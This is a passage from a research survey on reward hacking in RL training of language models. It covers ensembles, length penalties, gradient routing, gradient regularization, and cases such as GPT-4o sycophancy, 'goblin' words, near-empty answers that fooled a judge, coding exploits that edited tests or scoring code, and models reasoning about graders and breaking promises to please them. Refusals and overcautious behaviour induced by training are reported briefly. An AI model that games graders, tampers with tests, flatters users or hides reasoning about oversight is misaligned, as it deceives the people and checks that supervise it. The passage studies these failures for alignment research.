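Comparing ways to combine scores from several reward models provides another test. Suppose five models have independent errors that follow the earlier power law, P(X > t) = t⁻³. One enormous error is enough to raise the average above a high threshold t, so the average still has a power-law tail and exceeds t about 1/25 as often as a single model's error does. The lowest of the five errors exceeds t only if all five do. At t = 1,000, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the average and 10⁻⁴⁵ for the lowest.

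If policies were finding enormous errors peculiar to one reward model, taking the lowest score in an ensemble should work far better than averaging the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between methods, with the average usually at or near the top. Conservative methods did do better in the noisy best-of-n experiments by Coste and colleagues, but moderate errors could produce the same result.

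Later work also points to shared errors as the main limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging reward models from separate training runs reduces reward hacking. But the average can converge only to the expected result of the training process, which includes any bias that every run shares. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers did about as well under PPO as three separate models. Since the three outputs shared the rest of the network, the benefit of averaging did not depend on the models having different internal representations.

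Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If all the errors are equally correlated, this implies a correlation of 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. In a separate test on school mathematics, selecting answers with five models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, and no other method of combining scores clearly beat the plain average.

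Language-model judges have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using several judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late collapse in accuracy. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a doubt shared by several judges leads the trained model to refuse to answer, and that using a jury does not prevent this.

### Removing one bias at a time

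A length penalty targets one known smooth bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests the effects of such a penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues audited. The penalty subtracts λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and the experiment included four 600-step runs each for λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
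|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But with λ at 8, the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, because removing one bias redirects training towards another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because it adds words, while the reward model already favors confident answers.

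This explanation fits the audit by Fein and colleagues, in which this reward model penalized hedging. But the researchers who added the length penalty did not test whether the policy was responding to the reward model's preference for confidence. The penalty could also have discouraged hedging directly. With λ at 8, the penalty subtracts 0.7 points for a nine-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", however the reward model scores it. Most of the overconfidence also came from lost accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of them because accuracy fell.

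The strength of the penalty also matters. With λ at 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance. With λ at 8, answers were 11% shorter than before training, so the penalty had replaced a drift towards longer answers with a bias towards shorter ones.

The new problem can be excessive caution rather than overconfidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Miao et al. (2025), who used the same form of length penalty with PPO and a different reward model. Their policies gave overly cautious refusals late in training.

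### Why a fixed test set can miss the substitution

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by counting how often it picks the better of two. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such test can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. The proof varies only the base policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed. The test results are then identical, but the correction improves the optimal policy for some base policies and worsens it for others.

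This can happen because the effect of a correction depends on which traits are correlated in the policy's outputs. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed under the base policy, and that the reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length. With β at 1, this bias shifts the optimal policy's confidence by r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between length and confidence.

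If longer answers contain more hedging and the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, the length bias has been lowering confidence by half a standard deviation, and removing the bias lets confidence rise by that amount. If the correlation is zero, removing the bias leaves confidence unchanged. The corrected reward model gets the same results on the fixed test set in both cases. The substitution in this example requires only two common traits that tend to vary together, not rare outputs.

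A test can distinguish the possible outcomes of a correction if it compares policies optimized with and without it and measures both the true reward and other biases in their outputs. Even then, it can miss a bias that it doesn't measure. Researchers examined 30 published works on such corrections and found that none had reported all of this evidence. In five, including two that the researchers retested, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the policy's outputs but did not track other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. These gaps leave the corrections' success unproven, but they do not show that the corrections fail.

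A retest of two length corrections used five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. One correction estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that effect from the reward. On open-ended prompts, it reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average strength among answers to the same prompt rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers only within a prompt, so the correction needed to reduce the within-prompt correlation instead.

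The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes an internal direction that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. It weakened the within-prompt correlation in all five reward models, and four of them then chose slightly better answers, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against their uncorrected versions. This suggests length was a real but minor source of error in those four.

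### Penalizing only the hacks a monitor detects

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found a similar substitution among distinct hacks. They used the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, which let a model cheat by editing the test or the puzzle. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that cheated in 4.7% of answers. In 2.0% of answers it replaced the test with one that always passes, in 1.6% it removed the check on how it used the numbers, and in 0.8% it changed the puzzle. An automatic monitor flagged only the always-passing tests.

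Without intervention, always-passing tests spread to most of the model's answers. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, this hack disappeared, but the model learned to remove the check on the numbers in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. This second hack had been the most common undetected hack at the start, which fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that initial frequency matters, although a single case cannot establish the pattern.

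Gradient routing uses the monitor without changing the reward. Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to the model, one permanent and one disposable. Flagged answers updated only the disposable neurons, while other answers updated both sets. After training, they deleted the disposable neurons. In the puzzle experiment, they also trained the permanent neurons separately on programming problems that offered no way to cheat.

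Before the deletion, the model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and its success rate on puzzles that allowed no cheating was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both sets of neurons on every answer and then deleted the disposable ones, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

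The disposable neurons may have absorbed most of what the model learned about cheating, including the hacks that the monitor missed. But Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. Once always-passing tests are common in a GRPO group, another hack with the same reward has little advantage, so the model may never learn it. The disposable neurons may also make undetected hacks likely enough during training that each one causes only a small update to the permanent neurons.

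The lack of advantage cannot be the whole explanation, because routing also worked in supervised training on a fixed set of answers, where the model does no exploring. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. Without routing, the model cheated on about 80% of the tasks. However, the experiment ran each method only once.

Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties lead to undetected hacks, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice. In the puzzle experiment, the model already used each kind of hack before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore shows how training moves the model between hacks it already uses, but does not test whether training would find an isolated outlier.

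### Do flat optima avoid narrow peaks?

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy reward. Their method, gradient regularization, maximizes

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the size of its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favors flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the average reward.

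Ackermann and colleagues connect flat optima with accurate rewards by considering a policy with numerical actions and Gaussian noise. Changing the policy's parameters moves its average action. If this hardly changes the average reward, and the proxy reward is smooth enough, the reward must also be fairly flat over nearby actions. The policy will therefore rarely sample two nearby actions with very different rewards.

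They then assume that the true reward can change by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose two actions lie within a distance δ of each other, but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. If K is greater than Lδ, the true reward cannot differ that much, so the proxy reward must be wrong about at least one of the actions. Let P be the probability that two sampled actions form such a pair. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how badly it predicts preferences, then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

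2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where σ converts a score gap into a predicted probability of winning. With K = 3 and Lδ = 1, the extra loss is at least 0.098 · P.

A flat optimum makes such pairs rare and so removes this source of error. But the formula gives only a minimum for the loss, so the reward can be inaccurate even when P is zero. For example, a reward that rises slowly with length may be badly wrong without giving any two similar answers very different scores. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a flat optimum where the reward is wrong, although they did not observe this. They also note that distances between texts are hard to define, so the derivation does not apply directly to language models.

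In their experiments with Qwen2.5 models, gradient regularization nevertheless did better than a KL penalty. The table shows win rates against reference answers for open-ended requests and accuracy for school mathematics.

| Task, source of reward and model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, reward model, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
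| Mathematics, language-model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The gradient grew as this hacking began, but it also tends to grow when any well-rewarded habit is spreading and only some outputs have it, so the growth does not establish that the hack was a narrow peak.

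Flatness in the parameters also differs from smoothness over outputs. If a tabular policy produces one output that scores 3 with probability π, and all other outputs score 0, the gradient on that output's logit is 3π(1 − π). This is tiny while the output is rare, reaches 0.75 when π is one half, and falls to 0.0003 when π is 99.99%. A policy that has fully learned an isolated outlier is therefore at a very flat optimum, even though the reward drops abruptly for every other output. Gradient regularization would resist this outlier mainly while the policy was partway to learning it.

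A smooth bias can have a constant gradient, as in the earlier example where one parameter controls length and the reward rises steadily with it. The regularization penalty is then the same at every length, so it does not push the policy towards longer or shorter answers.

The success of gradient regularization is thus only weak evidence against the view that policies settle on broad biases. Regularization also improved accuracy with rule-based rewards, where Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the policy focusing less on an easy formatting reward. Part of its benefit may therefore come from more balanced training. But the gains were much larger with the language-model judge, which suggests that regularization also reduces exploitation of reward errors.

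### Fixes that work for another reason

Some fixes reduce hacking simply because they keep the policy closer to the base policy. Suppose the scores of five reward models each have a standard deviation of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.77. If β stays the same and training does not normalize the rewards, the KL penalty acts as if it were 29% stronger. An ensemble could therefore reduce hacking even if its members had identical biases and differed only in noise that no policy exploited.

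Shrinking every score by the same factor cannot explain the best-of-n results of Coste and colleagues, because it does not change which answer wins. Eisenstein and colleagues accounted for KL divergence when they compared policies trained with PPO. But shrinking the scores can affect the results of any study that compares only final performance. Results from reward ceilings and chi-squared penalties are also ambiguous, because both fixes can limit broad drifts as well as rare exploits.

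A better test would compare policies at the same KL divergence and measure how often the targeted error appears in their outputs. It would also include a control fix that restrains training just as much but targets an error the policy does not exploit. If the control reduced hacking as much as the original fix did, the original fix's success would not be evidence that the policy had been exploiting the targeted error.

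## What has been seen in large training runs

Developers of commercial models rarely publish the reward scores or saved policies that would show how a reward error spread. But they have described a few failures in enough detail to judge roughly how large the error was, how often the model exploited it before training, and whether intermediate scores led up to it. Academic groups have described other failures from their own runs.

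### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI trains on several reward signals, each with its own weight. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably contributed because they can favor agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company "focused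 too much on short-term feedback".

An invented example shows how reweighting can create a bias. Suppose each degree of flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the primary signal and raises it by 2 points on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each degree lowers the total reward by 0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2, and training starts to push the policy towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

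This case looks like a smooth bias. Language models often agree with users, and agreement comes in degrees, so a slightly more flattering answer can earn a slightly higher score. OpenAI did not publish the scores, so the size of the error is unknown. But users in a small trial before release seemed to like the model, and a fault confined to a few rare answers would be unlikely to have that effect. The model also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

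### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to a specific reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. Later models used these words even more.

The main source was training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many per answer as in other responses.

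The goblin habit doesn't exactly fit the description of a smooth bias or an isolated outlier. An answer either mentions a goblin or doesn't, whereas length varies gradually, and OpenAI does not report whether a second goblin increased the reward further. But the model already used such words occasionally, so training could sample and reward them without intermediate scores leading up to them, as with the planted keywords in controlled experiments.

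The reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it, as one would expect if both kinds of answer share features inside the model. OpenAI says the habit can also spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. A reward error in training one model can therefore make a trait more common in the base policy of the next, which gives reinforcement learning more examples to amplify.

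### Short openings that satisfied a judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a research run that failed much more completely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with reference answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response against the reference and replied yes or no, for a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and most of the others were similar openings with no solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

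The judge overrated a whole class of nearly empty responses, so the policy did not have to find one particular string. On five sets of test questions, the judge accepted "Thought process:" in 67% to 91% of cases, "Solution" in 69% to 91%, and a single colon in 49% to 91%. The error looks like an isolated outlier at first because a two-word response to a hard question is unusual, and this one earned full marks.

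The researchers' fix also suggests that these errors had a common cause. They trained a new judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences from ordinary solutions, which they labelled as wrong. None of the ten test phrases appeared among those sentences, but the 7-billion-parameter version of the new judge never accepted any of the phrases in more than 2.9% of cases. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted them in up to 11.5% of cases.

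The run's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.01. If ordinary responses received an average reward of 0.5 and the empty openings 0.9, switching entirely to one opening would gain 0.4, ignoring the run's reward normalization. For an opening with base probability p, the penalty would be 0.01 · log(1/p), which is less than 0.4 for any p above about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The penalty would therefore have done almost nothing to prevent the collapse once the policy had found the opening.

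It is less clear how the policy found it so quickly. The whole run scored about 120,000 responses. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a smaller Qwen model produced similar patterns about once in 9,000 responses, and by their timing rule exploitation would start after nearly three million responses. The 7-billion-parameter model may have produced bare openings more often from the start, or training may have led it to them through progressively shorter responses. Knowing the initial frequency would help to separate these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues do not report it.

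Not every imperfect judge causes such a collapse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that a policy exploited a judge that the researchers had fine-tuned to grade mathematics, but that training stayed stable with the same judge before fine-tuning and with a rule-based checker.

### Coding exploits and lists of labels

Exploits without partial credit are well known in programming tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes reward hacking as common in production training for coding, citing a 2025 report by OpenAI researchers. According to *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026), the exploits in such reports include tampering with tests, altering the scoring code and ending a program early. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two models from the same family on identical tasks and found substantially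 more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extensive reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3.

Like the hacks in *Countdown-Code*, these exploits usually earn the same reward as a genuine solution, so how quickly they spread depends largely on how often the policy tries them. Skipping a test and ending a program are ordinary programming operations, so a model that has learned from human code can write code that does either before any reinforcement learning.

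Helff and colleagues studied a subtler exploit in a logic task. Models read descriptions of several trains and had to give a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer labeled each train correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because a real rule would still work but a list would fail.

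They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. In the run with the original checker, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the renaming check's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero, so the flaw in the original checker had caused the cheating.

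Any particular list of trains is improbable and helps with only one problem, but the method of listing works on all of them. The method may have been rare at the start. The released version of the same 7-billion-parameter model never used it in 1,000 test problems, so if the starting model behaved similarly, its rate was probably below about 0.3%. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a run that scored 500 answers per step would produce about 12 examples in its first 250 steps. Training can therefore discover a strategy that is too rare to appear in an ordinary evaluation.

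The researchers also tested released models on these 1,000 problems:

| Model | Hard problems solved | Answers that passed only by listing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |

Olmo 3.1 had more of the same kind of training as Olmo 3, which fits the controlled experiment. The eight tested models that were not trained against automatic checkers never passed by listing, though Helff and colleagues had to infer how OpenAI trained its models. More than 90% of the lists came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. The hacks that Lyu and colleagues reported spread on hard problems because an accepted exploit competes with few legitimate successes there, and training could produce this pattern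 for the same reason.

### When a model reasons about its grader

The rise in cheating with reasoning effort points to the strongest objection to the view that training mostly exploits smooth biases. Most of the estimates in earlier sections assume the policy must produce a rare output by chance. But a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to analyze how the grader works and deliberately construct an answer that will pass.

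The probability of an output y is then a sum over all possible chains of thought c:

π(y) = Σ π(c) · π(y | c).

Suppose a model that isn't thinking about the grader would write a certain exploit once in a trillion attempts. If the model thinks about the grader in 1% of its chains of thought, and one in a thousand of those leads to the exploit, the overall probability is one in 100,000. A run of 120,000 answers would then have a 70% chance of including the exploit, compared with about one in eight million without such reasoning. Rewarding the exploit would also reinforce thinking about the grader, which could lead to different exploits on other tasks. The commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* had considered a similar possibility much more speculative.

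*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined a stage of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 that came before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about rewards or oversight that are not part of the task as the model sees it. This reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and capabilities. It increased even where the total length of reasoning stayed about constant, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. More recent training runs at OpenAI showed the same trend.

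A model can reason about a grader without the grader influencing its answer, so Højmark and colleagues tested the influence directly by changing what checkpoints of o3 believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on synthetic documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards completing tasks and company leaders prefer honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, never a model acting on them. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

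| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also tended to follow the grader's preference more on neutral matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an OpenAI model with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

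These results weaken the argument from sampling, because the copies changed their behaviour after only reading about what the grader rewarded, without earning any reward for doing so. But the experiment did not involve rare outputs. Breaking the promise was already the late checkpoint's usual choice before the researchers changed its beliefs, and both kinds of quotation mark are common in code. The results show that beliefs about a grader can make a model switch between familiar options, which is easier than inventing an exploit.

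Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, according to a summary by Højmark and colleagues. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward. The representation therefore contributed to its score, though it may have done so by helping the model guess what the task required as well as by helping it exploit the grader.

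A reasoning model can also create intermediate steps that the reward does not provide. In one test from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover a hidden way to cheat, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol used early submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Neither case involved parameter updates, but similar searches could happen within a single attempt during training. The reward would then reinforce the whole search, even if the final exploit was too improbable for the policy to produce directly.

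### Were the exploits already in the repertoire?

Defenders of the smooth-bias view can reply that reasoning models mostly use exploits they already know. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare across all of o3's training environments during the stage they studied, even as reasoning about graders increased. If such reasoning quickly made improbable exploits common, successful hacking should have increased too.

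The *Countdown-Code* experiments also suggest that the model cheated more from habit than by inventing new exploits. Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model used almost only one method of cheating, and a model that searched afresh for a loophole each time would probably have varied its method more. The fine-tuned model cheated in 85% of its sampled answers, and in 96% when it always chose the most probable next token.

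A forum post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, draws a related distinction between reflexes instilled by reward and the flexible pursuit of reward. It argues that current models' irritating habits in everyday use look like reflexes, because the habits persist even when a model acknowledges that the user dislikes them. One of the researchers behind the metagaming study objected that models do adapt to what they believe graders want, and cited the experiment with synthetic documents. The author agreed, but maintained that the two phenomena are different and that everyday use mostly shows reflexes.

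The strength of the reply depends on what counts as a repertoire. If it means the exploits that a model already uses in a measurable share of its answers, the reply is a real restriction, but it can fail. Deng and colleagues note that a policy with little hacking at first may still discover an exploit and amplify it rapidly. If the repertoire includes anything the model could work out by reasoning, the reply amounts to accepting the objection, because the repertoire then covers a great many outputs with tiny initial probabilities.

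Reasoning probably helps a model find rare errors during training mainly when those errors make sense to someone who knows how the grader works. A model that understands software can infer that a checker tests only certain cases, and perhaps how to satisfy it without solving the problem. But it can't infer that a learned reward model gives an enormous score to one particular piece of gibberish, because that score follows from no principle it could know. It would need to query the reward model many times, as the gibberish searches did.

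### Which errors get noticed

The known incidents are a biased sample of what training has exploited, because someone had to notice each one. OpenAI included goblins in its first check of verbal habits only because a safety researcher had seen a few mentions and asked for them to be included. GPT-4o's flattery passed the company's tests and became obvious only after release.

Broad habits are much easier to notice than rare faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each of them asked one question, a habit present in 1% of answers would appear five million times a week. A fault in one answer per million would reach only 500 people, each of whom might take it for an ordinary mistake.

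An exploit's visibility during training depends more on its score than on how common it is. The debate over catastrophic Goodhart raised the point that an enormous reward should stand out in the logs. An exploit that passes a pass/fail check gets the same score as a correct answer, so it can remain hidden even if it is fairly common. The lack of public reports of extreme scores is therefore some evidence that they are uncommon in large runs, but the evidence is weak because developers can clip or correct such scores without telling anyone, and many current rewards have an upper limit that rules them out.

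The low rate of hacking in o3's training also counts only the hacking that was observed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that in o3's reasoning, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to oversight and grading. They discovered this only through extensive manual reading, and a search for words like "reward" or "grader" would have missed it.
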